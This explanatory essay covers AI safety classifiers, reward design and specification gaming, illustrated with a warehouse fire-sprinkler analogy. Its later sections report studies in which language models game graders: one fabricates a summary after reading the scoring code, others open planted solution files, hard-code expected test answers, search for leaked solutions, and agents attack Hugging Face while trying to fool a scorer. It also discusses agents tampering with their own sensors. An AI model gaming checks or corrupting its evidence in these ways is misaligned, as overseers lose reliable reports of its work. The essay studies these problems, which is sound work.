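Anthropic partly changed the rule for cybersecurity. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), may look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Anthropic expected this change and a more precise classifier to reduce interventions per session by about 60% in Claude Code, its programming tool. Some of that drop comes from allowing requests that the earlier rule was meant to block. That part makes the product more useful to security staff, but it isn't evidence that the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

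The arrangement has otherwise stayed in place. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same rerouting, with flagged cybersecurity requests going to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic has also extended the rerouting to Opus 5.5, the more capable successor to Opus 5. Opus 5 answers most biology questions itself, but Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable's and sends flagged requests back to Opus 5, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains. The same virology question can thus be acceptable for one model and blocked for the next, because a better answer could do more harm, which raises *C*_fn.

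### Two classifiers in sequence

Instead of soaking the stock 88 times a year, the warehouse owner can add a heat sensor and open the sprinklers only when both devices respond. Suppose the heat sensor responds to 90% of the fires that the smoke detector catches and to 1% of its false alarms. Over a million hours, that leaves about 89 real alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly half are now real. The system misses ten more fires, which costs $40 million, but avoids about 9,900 needless soakings, which saves $198 million.

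This works because dust rarely produces heat.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same design. Their first stage is a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the main model as it reads and writes. The model has already computed those numbers, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. If its score passes a threshold, a second classifier, made from the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

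final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The first threshold can be low because a false positive there only triggers some extra computation. In December 2025 the researchers ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, meaning it scored requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

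The researchers also found that the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. They think this is why combining a probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, much as a heat sensor adds more information to a smoke detector than a second smoke detector would.

The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for an earlier published version, which overstates how much the new design reduced refusals. The researchers' own version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so most of the drop came from other changes. The clearer gains were in compute, which fell to about 3.5% of that version's, and in resistance to attack.

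None of these rates can be compared directly with the 5% for Fable 5, because one measure is per query and the other is per session, which can contain many queries. Sonnet's classifiers also had a narrower scope, detecting requests for help with weapons, while Fable's covered most of biology and much of cybersecurity.

In their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues mostly chose thresholds without estimating *C*_fp or *C*_fn. They allowed a classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, and then measured how many attacks it stopped. People can agree on a refusal budget more easily than on how to quantify the harm of a biological attack. Choosing the budget still involves an implicit judgment about that harm, since someone who thought a missed attack was far worse would have accepted more refusals.

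### What the action costs

For most Fable users, a false positive does little harm, and the harm is reversible. They get a somewhat weaker answer and a notice, and they can edit the message and try again. However, Anthropic charges for certain blocked requests even when the model has produced no output, and the founder of a routing company told Axios that the interventions were one reason its users wanted to rely less on Claude.

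A case from 2021 had much worse consequences. Kashmir Hill reported it in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor. Google Flagged Him as a Criminal* (The New York Times, August 2022). A father in San Francisco photographed his son's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them as possible child sexual abuse. Google closed his account and reported him, and the police opened an investigation. They concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. He lost his email, phone number and years of family photos.

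The two actions need different thresholds because they differ in how much harm a false alarm does relative to a miss. Suppose that rerouting a harmless biology question does a hundred-thousandth of the harm of helping someone build a weapon. Rerouting is then worthwhile once the probability that the user is building a weapon exceeds about 0.001%. If wrongly reporting a parent does a tenth of the harm of missing an abuser, reporting is worthwhile only once the probability of abuse exceeds about 9%. Both ratios are invented, and people will disagree especially about the second, but a designer who uses one threshold for every action will build a system that reroutes too few questions or reports too many parents.

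Human review did not prevent the mistake. According to Hill, a moderator at Google would have looked at the photos before the company made its report. The moderator would have seen the same images as the classifier, without the nurse's request that explained them. The father told Google about his son's infection only when he appealed, after the company had closed his account.

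## Goals and rewards as outcome specifications

A warehouse owner who sets a smoke threshold must decide in advance when the sprinklers should open. An owner who asks only for low fire damage leaves the system to choose when to open them and what else to do.

The second owner gains a lot because nobody has to foresee every kind of fire and write down a response, and the system may find a response that nobody at the company would have thought of. But the owner no longer controls how the system limits the damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward function *consequentialist* if it depends only on the outcome. Under such a reward, an agent that ignores the night guard's orders scores as well as one that obeys them if both keep damage equally low, unless the owner has counted ignored orders as part of the outcome.

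People can often ask each other for just a result because they share so much background. A manager who tells a new employee to keep fire losses down doesn't need to add "without falsifying the inventory". Rehan, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* that AI systems typically lack this shared context and pursue goals literally, so a vague or narrow goal can lead to results nobody wanted.

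### Reward and return

Researchers usually express such a goal as a *reward function* *R*, which gives a number for taking action *a* in state *s*. The agent acts in steps and receives a reward *r* at each one. Its *return* is the discounted total

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 100 ten steps from now adds about 35 to the return. Chance also affects what happens, so the goal of training is a policy π with a high *value* *J*(π), which is the agent's average return when it follows π. When there is only one decision, this is the same expected-utility calculation as for the sprinklers.

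The designer still has to decide what to reward. One option is to reward a final state, for instance by giving 1 if the building is standing and the stock is dry in the morning, and 0 otherwise. This leaves everything else to the agent, but it gives the agent very little to learn from, because an agent that starts by acting at random may never reach the rewarded state.

Designers therefore often reward progress. The owner might give the agent one point for every square metre of fire it puts out. The agent now gets useful feedback from the start, but it can also earn more points by letting the fire spread and putting it out again. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) cites a textbook example of a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect more. The owner can close this loophole by deducting a point for every square metre that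 catches fire. Without discounting, the rewards then add up to the area burning at the start minus the area burning at the end, so a square metre that catches fire and is put out again adds nothing to the total.

The designer can also reward an action. Suppose the owner gives a reward of 1 at every step when the sprinklers are open while the smoke is above the threshold, or shut while it is below. An agent that follows this rule receives the highest possible return, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), whether or not the water puts out any fires. This reward is therefore a pattern specification, equivalent to the smoke-threshold rule. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) contains the simplest case, in which neither the reward nor the policies depend on the state. Each policy's value is then the same however the world responds to its actions.

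If the owner rewards the agent only for opening the sprinklers when there is smoke, and not for keeping them shut when there isn't, the agent gets more reward by causing smoke. A reward for an action works as a pure pattern specification only if the agent can get just as much reward when the action's trigger never occurs.

### What the written reward leaves out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the designer's task as a *reward design problem*. The designer has in mind a true reward, which they may be unable to write down, and an environment in which they expect the agent to work. From the reward functions they could write, they choose a proxy that should make the agent behave well in that environment, as judged by the true reward.

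In the researchers' version, a reward is a weighted sum of features, written *w* · φ. Here φ is a list of measurements of what the agent did, such as how long it took and how much grass it drove over, and *w* is the list of weights. Each measurement is multiplied by its weight, and the results are added up. A feature that the designer leaves out has a weight of zero, so the agent will give up any amount of it for the smallest improvement in a feature with a nonzero weight.

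The warehouse owner can't measure fire damage directly, so suppose the agent's reward is based on *recorded* damage, meaning the losses that inspectors enter in the inventory. Several plans lead to a low figure. Here they are with some invented yearly amounts:

| What the agent does | Recorded damage | Real cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts power to the chargers at night and shuts fire doors early | $20,000 | $25,000 |
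| Turns away any stock that could burn | $15,000 | $415,000 |
| Ships smoke-damaged goods before anyone inspects them | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Keeps rescheduling the inspection | $0 | $80,000 |

The owner wants the plan in the top row, which is the cheapest in reality but has the worst score, so the agent reschedules the inspection. If the owner penalises late inspections, the agent ships the damaged goods instead. If the owner then penalises customer returns, it turns away stock. It starts looking after the chargers only after a third correction. These corrections are easy here because the table lists every plan. When an agent searches through plans nobody has listed, each omission shows up only when the agent exploits it, and an owner whose inspections keep getting postponed may not notice even then. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a similar case, in which a cleaning robot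 rewarded for seeing no mess may close its eyes.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the agent should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it. The agent should interpret the reward in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

To do this, the agent needs a model of how designers choose rewards. The researchers assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. Let *w*\* be the true weights, *w̃* the weights the designer wrote down and *M̃* the environment they had in mind. Let φ̃ be the average measurements for an agent that optimises *w̃* in *M̃*. The probability that the designer writes *w̃* is then

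P(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M̃*) ∝ exp(β × *w*\* · φ̃).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliably the designer picks a proxy that works well in *M̃*. At β = 0, the designer picks a proxy at random.

The agent knows *w̃* and wants to infer *w*\*, so it applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

P(*w*\* = *w* | *w̃*, *M̃*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β × *w* · φ̃) / *Z*(*w*).

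P(*w*) is the agent's prior, or how plausible it considered the weights *w* before it saw the proxy. *Z*(*w*) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Dividing by *Z*(*w*) prevents weights from looking plausible merely because every proxy would have scored well under them.

In one example from the research, a robot has to reach a target. Its designer expects dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward for getting to the target quickly while staying off the grass where possible. The robot then encounters lava, which the designer never considered. If the robot takes the reward literally, lava has a weight of zero, and the robot drives through it when that is the shortest way.

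Inverse reward design gives a different result because the training environment had no lava. The lava measurement in φ̃ is zero for every proxy the designer could have written, so the lava weight drops out of both exp(β × *w* · φ̃) and *Z*(*w*), and seeing the reward doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava. It does change the robot's beliefs about grass, which was present in training. If the designer had liked grass, a proxy that kept the robot off it would have been a poor choice, so the robot can infer that the designer probably didn't like it.

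The robot also has to act on this uncertainty, and averaging over the possible weights doesn't help. Suppose it considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. The average is zero, so the robot drives into the lava again. The researchers instead have it sample weights from its beliefs and choose the route with the best worst-case score. If each step subtracts 1 from the score and the direct route takes six steps, one of them over lava, its worst-case score is −16. A ten-step detour over dirt scores −10, so the robot takes the detour.

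In small simulated worlds where lava covered 5% of the test maps, this robot entered lava less often than one that followed the proxy literally. It also did so in a harder version, where it had no lava feature, only 50 sensor readings per square, and the designer had fitted the reward to samples of dirt, grass and target. The method was less successful when the reward used the output of a classifier trained only on those three terrains. The classifier labelled some lava squares as "target", and the robot reasoned about rewards only after this labelling had removed much of the evidence that the terrain was unfamiliar.

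The warehouse owner could face the same problem with people. Suppose the system can put out fires without wetting the stock by flooding the building with carbon dioxide, and the owner has tuned the reward on simulated nights when the building was empty. Recorded damage doesn't include suffocation, so a literal agent would use the gas even with a guard inside. An agent using inverse reward design could notice that no simulated night included a person, recognize that the missing penalty isn't evidence that the gas is safe for people, and choose the sprinklers.

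The same caution makes the agent avoid new things that are harmless or useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they suggest that future systems should ask the designer in such cases. The method also needs a record of the environments the designer had in mind and a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If no combination of the agent's features can represent what the designer cares about, the agent can't infer the true reward.

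### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Instead of making the agent interpret its proxy, a designer might look for a proxy that is safe to take literally. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work out when one exists. They call two reward functions *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

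In other words, switching from π to π′ raises one reward and lowers the other. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy cannot lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it never ranks one set of rooms above another that the owner values more. Omissions can therefore be harmless if together they matter no more than any single thing included.

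But this holds only if the robot must choose a definite set of rooms. Suppose it can also toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. That policy is worth 0.5 on average under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 0 under the proxy and 1 under the owner's reward. The two rewards now rank these policies in opposite orders, so the proxy is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Their main theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states, all of them reachable, and finitely many actions, with at least two. The reward may depend only on the current state and action. The set of policies must contain an *open set*, which roughly means that it includes some policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly without taking it out of the set. Under these conditions, if neither the proxy nor the true reward is trivial (a trivial reward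 gives every policy the same value), the pair is unhackable only if the two rewards are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order.

The proof is easiest to follow for agents that can remember a coin toss. Two unhackable, non-trivial rewards share a best policy and a worst policy. Suppose some other policy is 70% of the way from worst to best according to the proxy, but only 40% of the way according to the true reward. Now consider an agent that tosses a weighted coin at the start and follows the best policy with probability 55% and the worst one otherwise. This agent is at 55% according to both rewards, so it is worse than the other policy by the proxy but better by the true reward, which makes the rewards hackable. Two unhackable rewards must therefore give each policy the same position between worst and best. The proof for policies without memory is longer and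 uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state.

Considering only policies that score within some margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help, because both sets contain open sets. Restricting the policies to a finite list does help. Skalse and colleagues show that for any true reward and any finite list, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. They required only that at least two policies on the list differ in how often they take each action in each state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this condition. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, the points must not all lie on one line. Two policies are therefore not enough, and another reward can only rank them the same way, rank them the opposite way or treat them as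 equal.

These results suggest that a designer who wants a guarantee should restrict what the agent can do. If an owner lets the agent choose among only five approved fire plans, the owner might be able to check that recorded damage ranks them correctly. But this restriction gives up much of the reason for letting the agent decide how to reach the goal.

The theorem doesn't show that training will find a harmful policy. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts any disagreement, however small and however unlikely the agent is to encounter it. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but this is too unlikely to worry about. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a much weaker guarantee, which compares only a reference policy and the best policy under the corrected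 proxy. The owner could make a similar comparison between the old sprinkler controller and the trained agent.

### Specification gaming in recent models

*Specification gaming*, or reward hacking, means scoring well on a specification as written while defeating its purpose. Older examples mostly come from games and simulated robots, but researchers now find this behaviour in language models doing office work and programming.

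In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a customer-service model had to send each customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers measured whether it left out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, a salesperson's assistant could reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In a third, the model had a set of data-entry tasks, one of which had an empty instructions file. Claude Sonnet 3.7 looked at the scoring code, saw that the code checked only the format, and made up a summary of an article it had never seen.

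All the leading models the researchers tested, mostly from 2025, gamed the specification in more than half of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often. The researchers also compared four pairs of open-weight models, where one model in each pair had received additional reinforcement learning for reasoning. This training raised the rate of gaming by between 32% and 170% (a 170% increase would take a model from 10% to 27%). The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the idea that models learn to game specifications from coding tasks with automatic graders. However, some of the models without the additional training could not get far enough in the harder settings to game them, so part of the increase reflects greater ability.

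Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted loopholes in text games such as Wordle so that software could detect when a model used one. The loopholes included a hidden file containing the solution and a bug in the game's code. Twelve models used them in 17.2% of runs on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate for one loophole didn't reliably predict its rate for another. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of runs but opened the solution file in only 10%. These figures don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work, where nobody has planted a loophole. The software also counted opening the solution file as a hack even if the model didn't use the solution.

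Most of the models hacked more when the games were harder. This makes sense if only the result counts, because the loophole then scores the same as honest play and becomes more attractive as honest play gets harder. In runs of ten Wordle games, models that had used the solution file once almost always used it again. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the same when they told models not to exploit particular features of a task, or gave them a way to give up.

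In programming, the grader is often a set of tests that the model can see. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. Nearly all the agents' programs passed almost all the visible tests. On tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines of code, the pass rate on hidden tests was up to 21 percentage points lower than on visible ones. On tasks with over 25,000 lines, the difference reached 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one.

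One agent clearly gamed the tests by producing a "compiler" that was really a 2,900-line table of the expected answers. But the researchers count the whole difference as reward hacking, even though much of it could come from genuine attempts with bugs in how their features interact. They also found smaller differences in more capable models, as one would expect if ordinary mistakes were a large part of it. A user who sees only the visible tests can't tell either kind of failure from success.

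In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested what nine models do when the answer isn't available. Gui gave them 20 hard tasks from three well-known software projects and removed the later versions of the code, which contained the solutions. Eight of the models still searched for the finished solution on some tasks instead of working it out. The ninth, Claude Opus 4.8, did something suspicious on only one task, and Gui considers what it did ordinary engineering. The two tasks on which no model searched for the answer were among the easiest.

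Gui thinks the models learned this during training, in environments where the answers had leaked. The study can't confirm that because it observed only the finished models, but such training would explain why they kept searching where there were no answers to find. The study included no models from OpenAI or Google, so its finding that nearly every model searches for answers doesn't cover theirs.

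The most serious known case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' records, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluator METR, reports their findings. About 700 agents took part. Many of the agents involved had been given tasks that, by mistake, were impossible to complete honestly. According to METR, the attack grew out of joint efforts to fool the automatic scorer, and the agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and warn that these AI analysts were often unreliable.

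OpenAI had specified an outcome, a passing score on a security task, and the agents treated information about the scoring as a way to get it. The literal-mindedness that Rehan and colleagues describe does not explain this well, because METR found that agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

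## Whether the two forms can be told apart

It seems natural to say that OpenAI's agents pursue a passing score and that a smoke-threshold controller only follows a rule. There are two arguments against this distinction. One is that anything that follows a pattern also has a goal, and the other is that every goal is itself a pattern, because something has to recognise when the goal is met. If either were correct, a designer choosing between the two forms would only be choosing between two descriptions of the same system.

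### A robot that shoots at blue things

In 2011 the blogger Scott Alexander published *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay about an imaginary robot with a camera and a laser. The robot moves forward, sweeping its camera around. If the blue component of any part of the image passes a threshold, it fires at that part of the scene and then carries on. Anyone watching would conclude that its goal is to rid the world of blue objects.

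Alexander then imagines a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot fires uselessly at the hologram each time it enters the room, but never at the projector, although destroying the projector would get rid of the blue. Next, someone covers the camera with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things look blue. The robot doesn't resist the lens or correct for it, and starts shooting yellow things. Adding a side module with human-level intelligence wouldn't change the robot's behaviour, because the module could understand holograms perfectly while the original program still controlled the laser.

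Alexander concludes that the robot "is a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Perhaps the Department of Homeland Security built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms. In that case the goal belonged to the department, and programmers lost it when they turned it into code.

A commenter on the essay disagreed, drawing on control theory, the study of systems that hold some quantity steady. The reply can be set out in steps:

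1. A control system acts on its surroundings to keep some quantity, the *controlled variable*, at a set value.
2. Keeping the variable at that value is what it means for such a system to have a goal.
3. A thermostat does this with temperature, and the robot does it with the number of blue objects, for which the set value is zero.
4. So the thermostat and the robot both have goals.

On this view, reading the robot's program explains its goal without showing that the goal doesn't exist, just as physics explains rainbows without showing that they don't exist. The hologram doesn't refute the claim either, because a thermostat is still a control system when the weather is too cold for its heater. The surroundings also matter, since a thermostat keeps the temperature constant in a heated room but is just a switch that flips at a certain temperature when it sits on a workbench. The smoke-threshold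 controller would also count as a control system, because its water usually removes the cause of the smoke.

Alexander answered that a goal, as he uses the word, persists when circumstances change. A robot whose goal really was to kill terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because that would leave more terrorists alive, whereas the blue-shooting robot does not stop anyone from fitting the lens.

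This dispute is partly about the word "goal", which control engineers are free to use in their own sense. But the third step has a weakness, as the commenter's thermostat shows. If someone puts a candle next to the sensor, the rest of the room cools while the sensor stays at the set temperature. The thermostat was controlling the temperature of its sensor, which normally matches that of the room. Similarly, the robot with the lens on removes things that look blue to its camera, and with the hologram it fails to do even that. A goal found this way depends on the pattern and on what the action happens to do in familiar surroundings, so it may not be the outcome the designer intended.

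Somebody could rescue the robot's goal by adding exceptions for lenses and holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, meaning drawing a line so wiggly that it passes through every data point and predicts nothing. The same trick works for any behaviour at all. Take any policy π and define

*U*_π(history) = 1 if every action in the history is the one π prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

For any policy π, we can define a utility function under which π always scores 1, the maximum. Every policy therefore maximises some utility function. This is true even of a stone, if lying still counts as its policy.

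This is correct but shows very little. Nobody can write down *U*_π without already knowing π, so learning that a system maximises it tells us nothing new about the system. *U*_π also scores actions instead of states of the world, so it is a pattern specification written as a utility function, like a reward for opening the sprinklers whenever the smoke passes a threshold. "Minimise the number of blue objects" is different because it is short and predicts what the robot will do in rooms it has never entered. It wrongly predicts that the robot will shoot the projector.

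### A hand in front of the camera

The opposite argument starts with a system that does have a goal:

1. A system can pursue an outcome only if something judges whether the outcome has occurred.
2. The judge, whether it is a person, a formula or a neural network, has only observations to go on.
3. Any test of observations amounts to a set *P* of observations that pass.
4. So whatever outcome the designer named, the system is really pursuing observations in *P*.

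A well-known early example of specification gaming comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), in which simulated robots were trained on people's judgments of their behaviour. One robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to block the camera's view with its hand so that the people judging it thought it was holding the object. They meant to reward grasping but were rewarding images that looked like grasping. OpenAI fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

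*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives a general model of the problem. In the model, a *delusion box* sits between an agent and the rest of the world and can replace any observation with another. The agent programs the box as part of its own action. The box at first passes everything through unchanged, and the paper asks which agents will start to use it.

An agent that maximises reward will, because its reward arrives as part of its observations and the box can set it to the maximum of 1. Suppose that the agent believes with probability *q* that the box works, and that it would earn an average reward of *r* without using it. Using the box is worth at least *q*. Not using it is worth at most *q* × *r* + (1 − *q*), even if the agent assumes that it would get full reward in a world without a box. The first quantity is larger once

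*q* > 1 / (2 − *r*).

If honest work earns half the maximum reward, the agent uses the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box works. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can become sure enough by exploring.

An agent with a goal uses the box too. Its utility depends only on whether its observations satisfy the goal, and the value of success halves with each step of delay. If reaching the goal takes twelve steps without the box, and the box can show the right observations after five, success through the box is worth 128 (2⁷) times as much. The agent will therefore use the box even if it thinks the box has only a 1% chance of working. An agent that tries to predict its observations will use the box to make them predictable. Of the four kinds of agent Ring and Orseau consider, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the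 world from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not full proofs.

In the warehouse, suppose that the outcome version's utility function scores sensor readings, giving full marks for clean air and dry stock. The system could then satisfy it by sealing the smoke sensor in a plastic bag. (Outsiders can falsify the evidence as well, but here the system does it to itself.)

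The argument shows that an outcome specification also has a match set, which includes every arrangement that merely looks like success. But "do whatever brings about an observation in *P*" and "if the observation is in *P*, do *a*" are still different instructions, even when *P* is the same set. Only a system that chooses actions by their effects would put a bag over its sensor to produce an observation in *P*, so the smoke-threshold controller would never do it, however easy it was.

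### Utility computed from a model

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, rejects the final step of the argument. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he proposes that an agent should first infer a model of the world from its observations and actions, and then compute utility from the state of the model. He gives his dogs as an example. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares whether they are happy, not whether he can see them. He therefore has a reason to avoid any delusion that would stop him from knowing how they are.

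For a warehouse that is either on fire or not, the utility of a history *h* is

*u*(*h*) = Pr(fire | *h*) × *U*(fire) + Pr(no fire | *h*) × *U*(no fire).

The history has to include the system's actions as well as its observations. Suppose the smoke reading implies a 10% chance of fire. If the system puts a bag over the sensor, the reading falls to zero, but the system's model includes the bag as the cause, so its estimate of the chance of fire stays at 10%. On the original figures, the expected damage is $200,000. Opening the sprinklers reduces this to $56,000, so the system opens them. A utility function of the readings alone could not distinguish clean air from a bagged sensor, because both produce the same reading.

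Hibbard gives a small example in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). An agent observes two on/off variables and scores a point whenever it correctly states the value of a third, hidden one. It can overwrite both of its observations, but it would then have to guess the hidden variable. It leaves them alone because it then gets the hidden variable right 99% of the time. This example favours his proposal, since the agent can't affect the hidden variable and can score only by knowing it. Hibbard concedes in the earlier paper that he argues from examples instead of proving a general result. He also notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need its senses. He answers that the real world always contains some randomness.

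One obvious objection is that the agent builds its model from observations too, which Hibbard acknowledges. He also accepts that a designer who doesn't know what the model will look like has to write the goal as a description for the agent to match to something in it. If the goal is for John Smith to be healthy, the agent must find both John Smith and his health in the model it has learned. This brings back pattern recognition and its errors. In a 2013 note on the same subject, Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair. He points out that an agent with such a bad model has simpler problems than self-delusion. That is fair, but it means his proposal protects an agent from deliberately corrupting its evidence and not from misreading it by mistake.

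Even the protection against deliberate corruption can fail if the agent is still learning what its goal is. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent that considers two utility functions possible. Both depend only on the state of the world, not on what the agent observes. Losing the game is worth −1 under the true function, to which the agent assigns a probability of 2/3, and +1 under the other. A neutral result is worth 0 under both. The agent treats each reward it receives as evidence about which function is correct.

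If the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to show a reward of +1, the evidence fits only the function that favours losing. The agent would then be certain of that function and would score 1 by it, so when planning ahead it prefers this to a neutral result worth 0. Everitt and Hutter propose allowing only actions after which the agent expects the same rewards as it would from an accurate sensor. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent tries to avoid it. They prove that this removes the incentive to tamper, but only for an agent that makes a single decision. An agent could also still corrupt its sensor by accident.

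Even Hibbard's utility is a function of the history *h*, so in principle one could erase the distinction by listing every history, marking the good ones and calling the list a pattern. But nobody could compile that list without first having the model and the utility function, and the list is as uninformative as *U*_π. Both translations are mathematically sound, but they discard the information that would have helped someone predict the system.

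### Comparing two explanations

If every system can be described in both ways, one can still ask which description explains its behaviour better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do this with probabilities. A "device" explanation describes a system as a mapping from inputs to outputs, while an "agent" explanation describes it by the function it optimises. They start with even odds and update on the observed behaviour:

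Pr(agent | behaviour) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d).

Here *M*_g is the probability of the system's observed behaviour, averaged over the agent explanations, and *M*_d is the same probability averaged over the device explanations.

The method was tested on a triangle moving through a grid of corridors that contained four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the cell in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows more than 100 trillion rule tables. An agent had one of the balloons as its goal and made occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was favoured by more than 200 million to 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was favoured by about 900 to 1. The agent explanation was also favoured when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. When the triangle followed the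 walls, the rule "turn right at a wall" explained its path better than a desire to avoid walls.

A thermostat is close to the borderline, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a much clearer case. Used without AlphaGo's look-ahead search, the network maps board positions to moves. Describing it as a device means listing an enormous number of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its play well. The test therefore favours calling the network an agent, even though it considers no outcomes while it plays.

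Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, identify two problems with this approach. If a system has only a few possible behaviours, no explanation can be much shorter than a statement of what it does. The test also looks only at actual behaviour, so it can give the wrong answer when a result is due to luck. For example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly will block the water as well as one optimised to do so.

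Both problems arise in the warehouse. On an ordinary night, both systems open the sprinklers when the chance of fire passes 2% and otherwise keep them shut. If the outcome version never has a reason to do anything else, the two systems' records for a year could be identical, and comparing explanations of those records could not tell the systems apart.

### Changing what the action does

Kenton and colleagues propose asking what a system would do if its actions had different effects. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy in that case. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because a wider pipe would not change the rock.

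Their example is a mouse on a patch of ice that can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets it the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and choosing left with probability 0.3. Now make the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times out of four. The probabilities swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese should start choosing left. A mouse with a fixed habit of going right would look just the same on the original ice but would not switch.

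A further experiment reveals the mouse's goal by making its position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, position mattered to it only as a means. Breaking the link between real and recorded damage could likewise reveal which of the two a fire system is working to reduce.

The definition requires that the system have some way to find out about the change, as the mouse might by learning over many trials. Without this condition, even a person would fail the test whenever someone changed the world without their knowledge. The information must also reach whatever chooses the actions, so the blue-shooting robot fails even with a brilliant side module, because the module has no control over the shooting.

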